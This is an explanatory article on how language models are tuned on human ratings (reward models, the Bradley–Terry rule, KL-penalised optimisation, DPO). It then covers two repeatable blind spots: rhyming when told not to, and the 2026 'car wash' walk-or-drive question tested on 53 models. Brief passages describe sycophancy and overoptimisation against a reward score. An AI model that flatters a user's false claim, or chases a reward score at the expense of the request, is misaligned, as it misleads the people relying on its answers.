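# Persistent blind spots in language models tuned on human ratings, and whether more training removes them

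## How models are tuned on human ratings, and what "more training" can mean

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or part of one). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way. Their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and give replies that people like. Much of this further training has relied on human ratings, in which people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best. The method made language models far more useful, but they still have blind spots, which are repeatable failures on some kinds of request. In these cases, the model gives a fluent, confident answer that misses what the prompt asked, even though its other answers show that it has the knowledge it needed.

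Whether more training fixes such failures depends on what is added and at which step of the process. "More training" can mean at least five different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the steps.

### From text prediction to instructions

Developers first run a model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush's name and then ran on into Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and the properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through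 the later training steps, also named Bush, but it answered in one sentence and gave his dates in office in another.

The next step is instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them, usually training the model to predict only the answer, not the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic description. It covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited. Hired contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for this step. Instruction tuning works by imitation, so each example pushes the model towards one answer and carries no information about which other answers would have been worse.

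### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging between two answers is easier than writing a good one, so the next step is to collect judgements. Ouyang and colleagues collected them for 33,000 prompts from about 40 contractors. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer, known as preference data. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these inferences could be wrong. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

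A model produces too many answers during training for people to rate them all. Developers therefore use the preference data to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs the score. It can differ in size from the model whose answers it scores. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for InstructGPT models with up to 175 billion.

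The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal to the logistic function of the difference in score:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r*(*x*, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose this answer over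 lower-scoring ones, and all of the answers might be wrong.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here *y*<sub>c</sub> is the answer the rater chose, *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one the rater rejected, and 𝔼 is the average over all recorded pairs. If the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.05 to the sum. If it scores 3 points lower, the pair adds about 3.05, so training adjusts the reward model most on pairs where it scores the rejected answer higher. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true or does what the prompt asked. Both affect the result only through the rater's choice, so if raters regularly prefer a certain kind of worse answer, a well-fitted reward model will score it higher too.

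Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate.

### Optimising against the score

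In the last step, the developers have the language model answer another set of prompts, which have no human labels (31,000 prompts for InstructGPT). They score the answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step is reinforcement learning, and it uses the reward model's scores in place of new human ratings. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

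The score is only reliable for answers that resemble those in the preference data. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the goal for each prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

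Here π is the tuned model, treated as a list of probabilities for all possible answers *y* to the prompt *x*. The starting model is π<sub>0</sub>, in practice usually the instruction-tuned model. The first term is the average score of the tuned model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two lists of probabilities are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the tuned model gives, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β reduces the weight of the KL penalty, so tuning can move the model far from π<sub>0</sub> to reach a high score.

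If the model could take on any probabilities whatever, the best choice would have an exact form:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of β times its score, and *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the goal turns it into (1/β) log *Z*(*x*) minus (1/β) times the divergence between π and π<sub>β</sub>. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π<sub>β</sub>, so π<sub>β</sub> maximizes the goal. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows the direction in which they change the probabilities.

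Suppose the starting model has a 10% chance of giving the answer a user needs and a 90% chance of giving a plausible answer that misses the point. If the reward model scores the needed answer one point higher than the other, β = 1 raises its probability to 23% and β = 3 raises it to 69%. If the reward model scores it one point lower, β = 3 cuts its probability to about half a percent. Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. In practice, an answer that the model almost never generates will almost never be scored, even if it would have scored well.

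Papers define β differently, so it helps to check the definition in each one. Ouyang and colleagues, Lambert, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) all multiply the penalty by β. Their β is the inverse of the one above, so a larger value means a weaker push.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers don't need a separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express an answer's score in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry rule, which uses only differences between scores, so developers can apply the loss directly to the language model. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes much of the engineering, but the ratings are still its only source of information about what a good answer is.

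Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the language model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger N acts much like a larger β, because the best of more answers tends to have a higher score.

### Five meanings of "more training"

Each part of this process can be scaled up separately, and a result about one part may not apply to another. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to vary these parts independently, including the size of the reward model, the amount and variety of its data, the number of answers sampled per prompt and the size of the language model.

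"More training" may mean a larger or longer-trained base model. This changes π<sub>0</sub> in the formula, the probabilities from which tuning starts, and usually adds knowledge, but it doesn't change the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, so on ordinary requests a modest amount of tuning outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. Blind spots, by definition, are not caused by missing knowledge. A better base model could still help by making the right answer more likely before tuning, but that has to be shown case by case.

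"More training" may also mean collecting more comparisons of the same kind, from similar raters on similar prompts under the same instructions. This improves the estimate of *r*. When raters disagree on more than a quarter of pairs, much of the disagreement is noise, which averages out as the data grow. A preference that most raters share does not average out, whether or not it is sound.

More training can also mean optimising further against the same reward model, through a larger β, more training steps, or a larger N at the point of use. This adds no new information about what people want. The model gets higher scores from the same reward model, but past some point higher scores can go with worse answers, which is called overoptimisation.

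A developer who knows of a particular failure can instead collect data aimed at it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues listed a failure to detect false premises among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. To address this, a developer could collect questions that rest on false premises and answers that point out the false premise, then use those answers either as demonstrations to imitate or as the preferred half of a comparison. The new dataset may be much smaller than the existing preference data, but it increases coverage, the extent to which the training prompts and candidate answers include the cases in which the model fails. Written demonstrations can also supply answers that the model would hardly ever have produced on its own.

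Finally, "more training" may mean reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program replaces the reward model and compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. This reward does not depend on raters' preferences, and Shapira and colleagues argue that if it favours wrong answers, the fault lies in how the check was specified. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to verify an outcome does not settle what to reward or by how much, and developers may also care about style, consistency or length. The larger limit is that, while it is easy to write a program that checks a sum, it is much harder to write one that checks whether an answer took account of something the user left unsaid.

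### What laboratories do in 2026

Few current models are tuned on human ratings alone. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, from late 2024, already combined about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose responses could be checked. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied far more on checkable reasoning problems to train its R1 model, and finished with a round that combined rewards for checkable answers with reward models for general preferences. Several laboratories now train separate specialist models, for coding or mathematics for instance, and then train one final model to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten behind NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

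Other language models have also taken over much of the rating. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a judgement from a strong model. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI-generated data. The AI judge often works from written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise answers, and then to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the current document of this kind for the company's general-purpose models, and Anthropic says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was aimed at the values in it. Principles can also be introduced earlier in training. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories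 of AIs behaving admirably, and found that the improvement in its behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Rubrics fall between open-ended ratings and strict checks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a single prompt, which an AI judge marks one by one and combines into a score. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. In it, "exactly five" and "each from a different culture and period" are hard rules, while clarity and engaging language are softer principles. A rubric can reward what a hurried rater would overlook, if its writer, a person or more often another language model, noticed that the prompt required it.

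## What counts as a blind spot: the case of poems asked not to rhyme

The request "Write a non-rhyming poem" has one requirement and states it outright, so a rater or rubric writer has nothing to overlook. Yet through 2023 and into 2024, ChatGPT usually answered it with rhyming four-line stanzas. Those models are old now. Researchers have since counted how often nine models failed this way and compared a tuned model with its base version, so there is evidence about why the failure happens as well as how often.

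### Four conditions and a test of cause

A failure is a blind spot if it meets four conditions:

1. The request is clear. A competent reader would know what the user wants, even if the user leaves part of it unsaid, as someone does who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash.
2. The failure repeats, in fresh conversations and with small changes of wording.
3. The answer shows no doubt. The model hands over the work as if it had done what the user asked.
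4. The model has the knowledge it needed, and shows it when someone asks in another way.

The fourth condition takes the most work to check, because a model may be able to define something but not do it. The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* describes how GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, failed to write slant rhyme (a near match of sounds, as in "worm" and "swarm") even when the user had it define the term first. A prompt that gets the model to do what it failed to do before is much better evidence of the skill than a definition.

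Other failures can look much the same to the user. The simplest is ignorance. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo for the text of Walt Whitman's "Italian Music in Dakota", and all five times got the answer that Whitman had written no such poem. Another is inability, when the model lacks a skill. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes seven months of teaching a model to write Hebrew poetry through prompts alone. The model produced coherent free verse, which has no regular metre or rhyme, but never learned to rhyme consistently in the classical style. A third is a wrong guess about an ambiguous prompt, as when a user asks for "something short for my sister's birthday", hoping for a toast, and gets a poem.

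A model that refuses, as it may when asked to imitate a living poet, at least tells the user that the job isn't done. Invented facts are false claims that can appear in an answer that otherwise does what the user asked. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has long experimented with poetry from language models, preserved an example in *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*. While working on a poem by William Empson, an early GPT-3 model invented a story about Empson burying a box in a school garden in 1916 with his name in code inside. Sycophancy depends on the user's opinion. If a model agrees with a user who insists that "love" and "move" are a perfect rhyme, the error should disappear when the user asks without giving a view.

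A blind spot can meet all four conditions whether it comes from the base model's training text, the demonstrations used in instruction tuning, or the ratings. To narrow down the source, a tester can give the same task to the base model or to a version from an earlier stage of tuning. If that model succeeds where the finished model fails, later training introduced the failure. If the base model fails in the same way, tuning at most preserved the failure or made it more frequent.

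Base models don't follow instructions, so the tester has to rewrite the request as the opening of a document that a suitable answer would naturally continue. A base model that seldom manages a rhyme can also pass the test by accident, because it will produce plenty of unrhymed poems regardless of the prompt.

### Two years of rhyming

Every week for about a year, up to early 2024, Branwen gave ChatGPT the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem". It almost always wrote rhyming quatrains or a ballad. When Branwen objected, it rhymed again, sometimes while correctly pointing out which of its words rhymed. Branwen flagged hundreds of these failures to OpenAI and raised them with its staff on social media. Nobody defended the behaviour, but it didn't change for a long time. When Branwen described the tests, ChatGPT had only just begun to produce valid poems, and they were a small minority. Branwen later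 estimated that the success rate had risen unevenly during 2024, from zero to nearly half.

In a separate conversation ChatGPT could explain what rhyme was, which satisfies the fourth condition only weakly. Other users found prompts that produced a non-rhyming poem. In February 2024 one of them first asked GPT-4 whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to a request for a non-rhyming one. It said no, and when the user then asked for a short non-rhyming poem, it wrote one. When the user instead began by asking for the poem, GPT-4 rhymed, and it kept rhyming after the user pointed out the failure and asked it to try again. A Twitter thread by JeffLadish (2023) recorded a more roundabout method. GPT-4 kept rhyming when told not to, and gave bizarre justifications. But it succeeded if the user first asked for a list of words that didn't rhyme, and then for a poem with one of those words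 at the end of each line. GPT-3.5 failed even with the list.

Full transcripts show that correcting the model helped little. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT*, asked for twenty lines about breakfast in the style of Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Milton used blank verse, which has a regular metre and no rhyme, but ChatGPT's lines rhymed. Davis explained the fault and asked again three times, and each new version rhymed. In another session the model correctly quoted the opening of Longfellow's *Evangeline*, which is also unrhymed, then wrote three imitations of it in rhyming couplets. Davis concluded that ChatGPT had "serious blind spots" and was apparently unable to write blank verse.

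### How often models rhymed

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) measured the habit on a larger scale. It compared about 5,700 poems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 24 forms and styles with about 3,700 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations. About 90% of the poems from each model had at least one end rhyme, against 65% of the human poems. Because a single rhyme puts a poem in that count, the share of lines that rhyme is a better measure. It was about 64% for GPT-3.5 and 65% for GPT-4, against 29% for the human poets.

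The two collections contain different mixes of forms, which could account for part of the gap. Free verse and prose poems make up over a fifth of the human sample and a twelfth of the generated one, although the human sample also has a much larger share of sonnets, which usually rhyme. Some results don't depend on the mix. Every pastoral and every aubade (a poem about dawn) that the models wrote contained a rhyme, though neither form calls for one. Walsh and colleagues chart the results for free verse but don't give figures. In a smaller sample they marked up by hand, 74% of GPT-3.5's poems were mainly iambic (regularly alternating unstressed and stressed syllables), compared with 53% of GPT-4's. They thought GPT-4 had become better at leaving out metre when the form didn't use it.

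Imitations of Whitman should also be in free verse, since his poems don't rhyme. Sawicki and colleagues found that GPT models, including GPT-4, mostly imitated him in rhymed quatrains, and usually continued to after a user pointed this out and asked for something else. The models knew Whitman's poems fairly well. When asked for the text of ten, GPT-4 reproduced five almost word for word. Even when they filled GPT-4's prompt with 17 of Whitman's poems as examples, only about a quarter of its new poems broke away from the structured, rhymed style. They suspected that the choice of subjects affected the results, because their prompts used summaries of poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, some on themes far from Whitman's.

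Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, tested whether models follow an instruction not to rhyme, using more than 15,000 poems from nine models. A program marked a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly. When the prompt asked only for a poem, the models rhymed 95% of the time on average. When it asked for unrhymed verse, they still rhymed 53% of the time, with large differences between developers.

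| Who wrote the poems | Rhymed when the prompt called for unrhymed verse |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% |
| OLMo 2 | 83% |
| Claude (three models) | 50% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% |
| Postwar human poets, no prompt | 4% |

The average covers eight prompts. Five explicitly say that the poem should not rhyme, and the other three ask for free verse, blank verse or the style of Whitman. A model may rhyme in response to those three because it doesn't connect the name with unrhymed verse. According to Heuser, every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, while ChatGPT did worse on Whitman than some of the models that failed on blank verse. The program's false alarms can't explain much of the result, because it found rhyme in only 4% of the postwar poems.

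### What one sample can show

Branwen also tested whether tuning causes the rhyming. The model davinci-002 was the largest older OpenAI model still available that, as far as outsiders could tell, had no instruction tuning. Branwen gave it a line announcing a non-rhyming poem in free verse. It produced the title "PIZZA" and some clumsy, unrhymed lines about tomatoes and cheese, followed by an unrelated passage about five facilitators. Given the same opening line and title, ChatGPT with GPT-4 wrote five stanzas. The lines of the last stanza end in "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal".

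A single poem from each model can show that the model is able to succeed or fail at avoiding rhyme, but not how often it does either. If both models rhymed exactly half the time, a quarter of such trials would still produce an unrhymed poem from davinci-002 and a rhymed one from ChatGPT. Branwen states the general rule in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, writing that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

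A long run of failures is stronger evidence than a short one. If a model failed less than 94% of the time, the chance of fifty failures in a row would be below one in twenty, assuming the attempts are independent and the model stays the same. A year of weekly tests provides about fifty attempts, but OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT. Branwen recommended about ten attempts before drawing any conclusion, and even ten give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model with a true success rate of 50% will usually succeed between two and eight times in ten, so someone comparing two prompts on ten attempts each could easily see an improvement that isn't there.

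Two early judgements about whether chatbots could write unrhymed poems each rested on only a handful of answers, too few to support them. In early 2024 Branwen thought that Google's Bard chatbot, newly based on Gemini, might write non-rhyming poems reliably, but Gemini Pro had the highest failure rate in Heuser's count. Davis saw four rhymed answers in a row and concluded that ChatGPT could not write blank verse, but in Heuser's tests ChatGPT was the only model family that could. Different versions and prompts may explain some of the disagreement.

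The best evidence on the cause is Heuser's comparison of the base version of Llama 3.1 with the tuned version made from it, since both had learned from the same text. Heuser gave each model the first five lines of historical poems to continue to their original length, and discarded continuations that seemed memorised. On postwar poems, the tuned model rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model about 10%. The tuned model also rhymed more than the base model on poems from every earlier period.

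This gives rates where Branwen had single poems, and it makes tuning the likely source of the extra rhyme. The comparison covers all of tuning at once, so it can't show whether the imitation of written answers or the later use of preference data caused the increase. The prompt also never told the models to avoid rhyme. It measured how strongly each model tended to rhyme after an opening that suggested unrhymed verse, which is slightly different from disobeying an instruction. The tuned Llama model rhymed in only a quarter of its poems when a prompt called for unrhymed verse, fewer than any other model in the study.

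Earlier poetry programs had the opposite fault of often rhyming too little. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) found this in a comparison of systems that included Meta's LLaMA 3 and models built specially for verse. Learning to predict text, even poems, doesn't by itself make a model unable to stop rhyming.

### Raters, tokens or plain inability

The most direct explanation is that raters liked rhyme. Branwen suggested that some users of OpenAI's models had been experimenting with poetry and that the results had been shown to raters. Anyone can check whether a poem rhymes, but judging free verse takes more effort and confidence, and few raters are experts on verse, so rhymed poems would tend to win the comparisons. Branwen at first doubted that raters would mark down a poem for not rhyming when the prompt had asked for no rhyme, but later came to think it possible.

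A reward model could end up rewarding rhyme where the prompt forbids it even if raters never did so themselves. Most people who ask for a poem don't mention rhyme. If raters preferred rhymed poems on those prompts, and few prompts in the preference data ruled rhyme out, the reward model could learn that rhyme is good in poems generally. It would then score a poem higher for rhyming even when the prompt forbade it.

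Even a moderate preference for rhyme among raters could become a habit in the model. In the formula for the tuned model given earlier, an advantage in score multiplies the odds of an answer by *e* raised to β times that advantage. Llama went from 10% rhymed to 60% rhymed, which multiplies the odds by 13.5, so β times the advantage must be about 2.6. If β is 3, rhymed poems need a lead of only 0.87 points, which by the Bradley–Terry rule means that raters choose them about 70% of the time. If β is 1, raters would have to choose them 93% of the time. This is only an illustration, because it treats all of Llama's tuning as a single step with a single score, and Llama's real β may be different.

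Nobody outside the companies has seen the ratings, and OpenAI never explained the failure, so the support for this account is indirect. *GPT Poetry* discusses an experiment in which readers tended to prefer ChatGPT-3.5's poems to those of well-known poets, and Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* suggests that rhyme, the easiest feature to recognise, may have swayed them. The account also led Branwen to expect that Anthropic's training wouldn't affect the poetry of its early Claude models, because it relied partly on an AI's judgements, guided by written principles that don't mention verse. Early users did report more varied poems from Claude, but the three Claude models in Heuser's study rhymed half the time when they shouldn't have, more than ChatGPT did. Either AI judges share the taste for rhyme, or Anthropic's training had changed, or something besides raters caused the rhyming.

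Branwen's other explanation is tokenization. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens out of character sequences that often occur together. The model receives a number for each token, with no direct information about its spelling or sound. The numbers alone don't show that "cough" and "though" look alike but don't rhyme, or that "bough" and "cow" rhyme. The model has to learn rhymes from which words appear near each other in text, so it can memorise many pairs and still be unreliable on other words.

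On this view, tuning and tokenisation together cause the failure. A model that can't reliably detect how a line sounds can't predict how well an unusual poem will score, so a bland poem built from familiar rhymes is a safer choice. Tuning for a high score then pushes the model back to familiar verse. Branwen expected this tendency to strengthen with every token, so that a poem might begin without rhyme and start rhyming later. Heuser also describes models drifting back into rhyme despite instructions to avoid it.

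Recent studies confirm that models have trouble with sound. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) had versions of GPT and Claude mark the rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best in four of them, but it agreed with the human annotators as well as they agreed with each other only in French. The models sometimes imposed a common rhyme scheme on a poem with a rarer one, and so paired words that don't rhyme. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested rhyme identification in Modern Greek, and the best result was 54%, from Claude 4.5. GPT-4o's score rose from under 8% to 50% when the prompt had it reason step by step. Davis saw similar confusion in English in 2024, when ChatGPT wrote that "telephone" rhymed with "rotary".

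Models do seem to hold some information about rhyme, however. *What's the plan?* (2026) studied the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small tuned model from Google, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". Normally it ended the second line with "trick" or "stick". When the experimenters shifted the network's activity at the line break away from "-ick" rhymes and towards "-ore" rhymes, the model ended the line with "core". So the network already had some information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. The example can't show whether that information concerned sound or spelling, since "brick" and "trick" match in both. In another altered sample, the model stated that "brick" and "fore" rhyme.

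Tokenisation alone can't explain why tuned models rhyme when asked not to. Avoiding rhyme takes very little knowledge of sound, because most pairs of words don't rhyme. A base model also normally shares its tokens with the tuned model made from it, so they can't by themselves explain why the tuned model rhymes six times as often. The tokenisation account works only if tuning pushes the model to rhyme. A participant in Ladish's thread suggested that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 hard on rhyming to make up for the effect of its tokens, and had overdone it. No public evidence supports that guess or rules it out.

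The third explanation is that the models weren't good enough. One person who replied to Branwen compared the failure to ChatGPT's failure to write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two words doubled and two tripled. In both cases the model meets all but one of the constraints. It can also recognise the mistake afterwards, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Perhaps the link between "poem" and rhyme was so strong that the word "non-rhyming" had too little effect. If so, better models should fix the problem without any change to the ratings.

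This fits the word puzzle better than the poems. Branwen answered that davinci-002, a much weaker model, could write an unrhymed poem when GPT-4 did not. That answer relies on a single poem, and GPT-3 also had trouble rhyming on purpose, so its unrhymed verse may not show any skill. Heuser's Llama comparison is stronger evidence, because the base model rhymed about 10% of the time over many poems and was no more capable in general than the tuned version.

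Too many rhymed poems in the training text could have produced the habit even without ratings. Heuser tested this by checking which poems from several literary collections seemed to be in the models' training data. Those poems rhymed no more often than the rest. The collections leave out greeting cards, song lyrics and amateur verse, which are plentiful on the web and mostly rhyme, so the base models may have picked up some of the habit from those. But the two Llama models learned from the same text, so the text can't explain the difference between them.

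### A hidden ability or a lost one

The person who blamed inability replied to the comparison with older models that tuning changes a network's parameters, so it might have wiped out the ones needed for unrhymed verse. Branwen thought it much more likely that tuning had hidden the ability. Tuning of this kind tends to make shallow changes that people can often undo with a little further training or a carefully chosen prompt. It would be hard to restore a skill with so little work if the model had to relearn it from nothing.

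The prompts that worked on GPT-4 support Branwen on this point. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so when GPT-4 wrote an unrhymed poem after listing words that didn't rhyme, the network still had everything it needed, and the ordinary request had failed to bring it out. The 17 Whitman poems also brought out unrhymed verse in about one answer in four. The formula for the tuned model gives another reason to expect this, since it can make an answer very rare but can't reduce its probability to zero.

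But the formula treats every prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so tuning can damage one ability while improving something else. GPT-4's unrhymed poems show that it could still avoid rhyme, but they are weak evidence of whether it could write free verse as well as its base model. When no prompt brings out an ability, the model's outputs don't show whether the ability is hidden or lost. One way to find out is to try restoring it with a small amount of training.

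### The recovery since 2024

Branwen's retrospective describes a rise and fall in the quality of machine poetry. GPT-3 couldn't rhyme reliably. The first ChatGPT, in November 2022, rhymed easily, but Branwen then found that it "could only rhyme". That was a slight exaggeration, because one of the ChatGPT completions of Empson's rhymed poem that Branwen saved from 2022 hardly rhymes. Branwen says good poetry came back in late 2024 and 2025.

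Branwen credits most of the recovery to reasoning and to changes in tuning, but says the share of each is unclear. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-pro, write out long working before they answer, which gives them room to revise a draft and move away from the default style. Branwen also notes that models became more capable generally and that some laboratories started working on the problem directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics in training Kimi K2, which Branwen regards as the most prominent example of a fix to RLHF.

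Newer models can produce unrhymed verse with enough help. Branwen has since used several of them on a set of poems that included alliterative verse, which links words by their opening sounds instead of their endings. Other models criticised the drafts, and GPT-5.4 Pro revised them. This procedure reveals little about what a user gets from a plain request. Heuser's study covers models from about 2023 to 2025, and no published count as large appears to cover the models of 2026. The available evidence suggests that the failure is much rarer than it was, but nobody has measured its current rate.

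The cause of the improvement is just as uncertain. Laboratories changed the size of their models, the reasoning and the ratings at about the same time, and no one has published an experiment that changes only one of them and counts the rhymes. In early 2026, studies still found that models had trouble identifying which words rhyme, at least outside English, even though unrhymed poems had already become easier to get. If both findings hold for the same models, the improvement didn't require better recognition of rhyme, and changes in tuning or the extra room for revision are more likely causes.

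## Questions with an unstated requirement: the car wash test

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 leaves its requirement unstated, unlike a request for an unrhymed poem. The user wants to wash a car and asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The person who posted the question on Mastodon had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

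### The 53-model test

Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, published a larger test, described in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper gave each model the question with no other instructions and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose correctly. Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five were right in all ten runs (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right in some of them, and 33 were never right.

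The single runs overrated some models and underrated others. Perplexity's Sonar passed its first run by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 failed its first run, then passed six of its ten later runs.

Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven models did better. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since Wunderlich recommends its tools for adding context to prompts. However, Opper published the data from every run, and academic researchers have since found the same kind of failure with their own questions.

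### Whether the models have the knowledge

More than a quarter of the people also chose to walk, but people tapping one of two buttons may not read closely. Some social media users blamed the question, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. On a set of similar questions described below, however, trained and paid raters chose the answer that met the hidden requirement 96.5% of the time, so a careful reader can tell what the user needs.

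It is harder to show that the models know the requirement. In Opper's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, and then recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, followed each wrong answer from the same model by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself 95% of the time, though the follow-up question nearly states the answer.

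In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a better check on a different set of questions. Each question describes an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that could be used in a calculation. The researchers took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the task. All four models tested this way answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Because the researchers left out cases in which the model never mentioned the problem, the result may overstate how often the knowledge is there.

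Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied the internal activity of two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Simple classifiers could detect the hidden requirement from this activity more than 88% of the time. The researchers then transplanted activity from another run into each model, which moved one strongly towards the right answer and had almost no effect on the other. Both models held the information, but the transplant showed a way to use it in only one of them.

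### A requirement that shifts the answer without governing it

The most thorough study of the failure is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They began with seven open-weight models: five versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" where its answer would begin, and read off the probabilities of the next word being "walk" or "drive". The score was

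$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favours walking. A score of zero means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of walking by about 2.7.

They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. If a model's answer depended on the car having to be at the car wash, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and in the clearest case would not change with distance. If the model mainly judged the distance, its car wash score would fall as the distance grew, as the coffee shop score does.

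All seven car wash curves fell with distance. Their correlation with the coffee shop curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. The car wash curves were lower by an average of 2 to 10 points, depending on the model, so the requirement had an effect, but for six of the models it was too small to change the answer over short distances.

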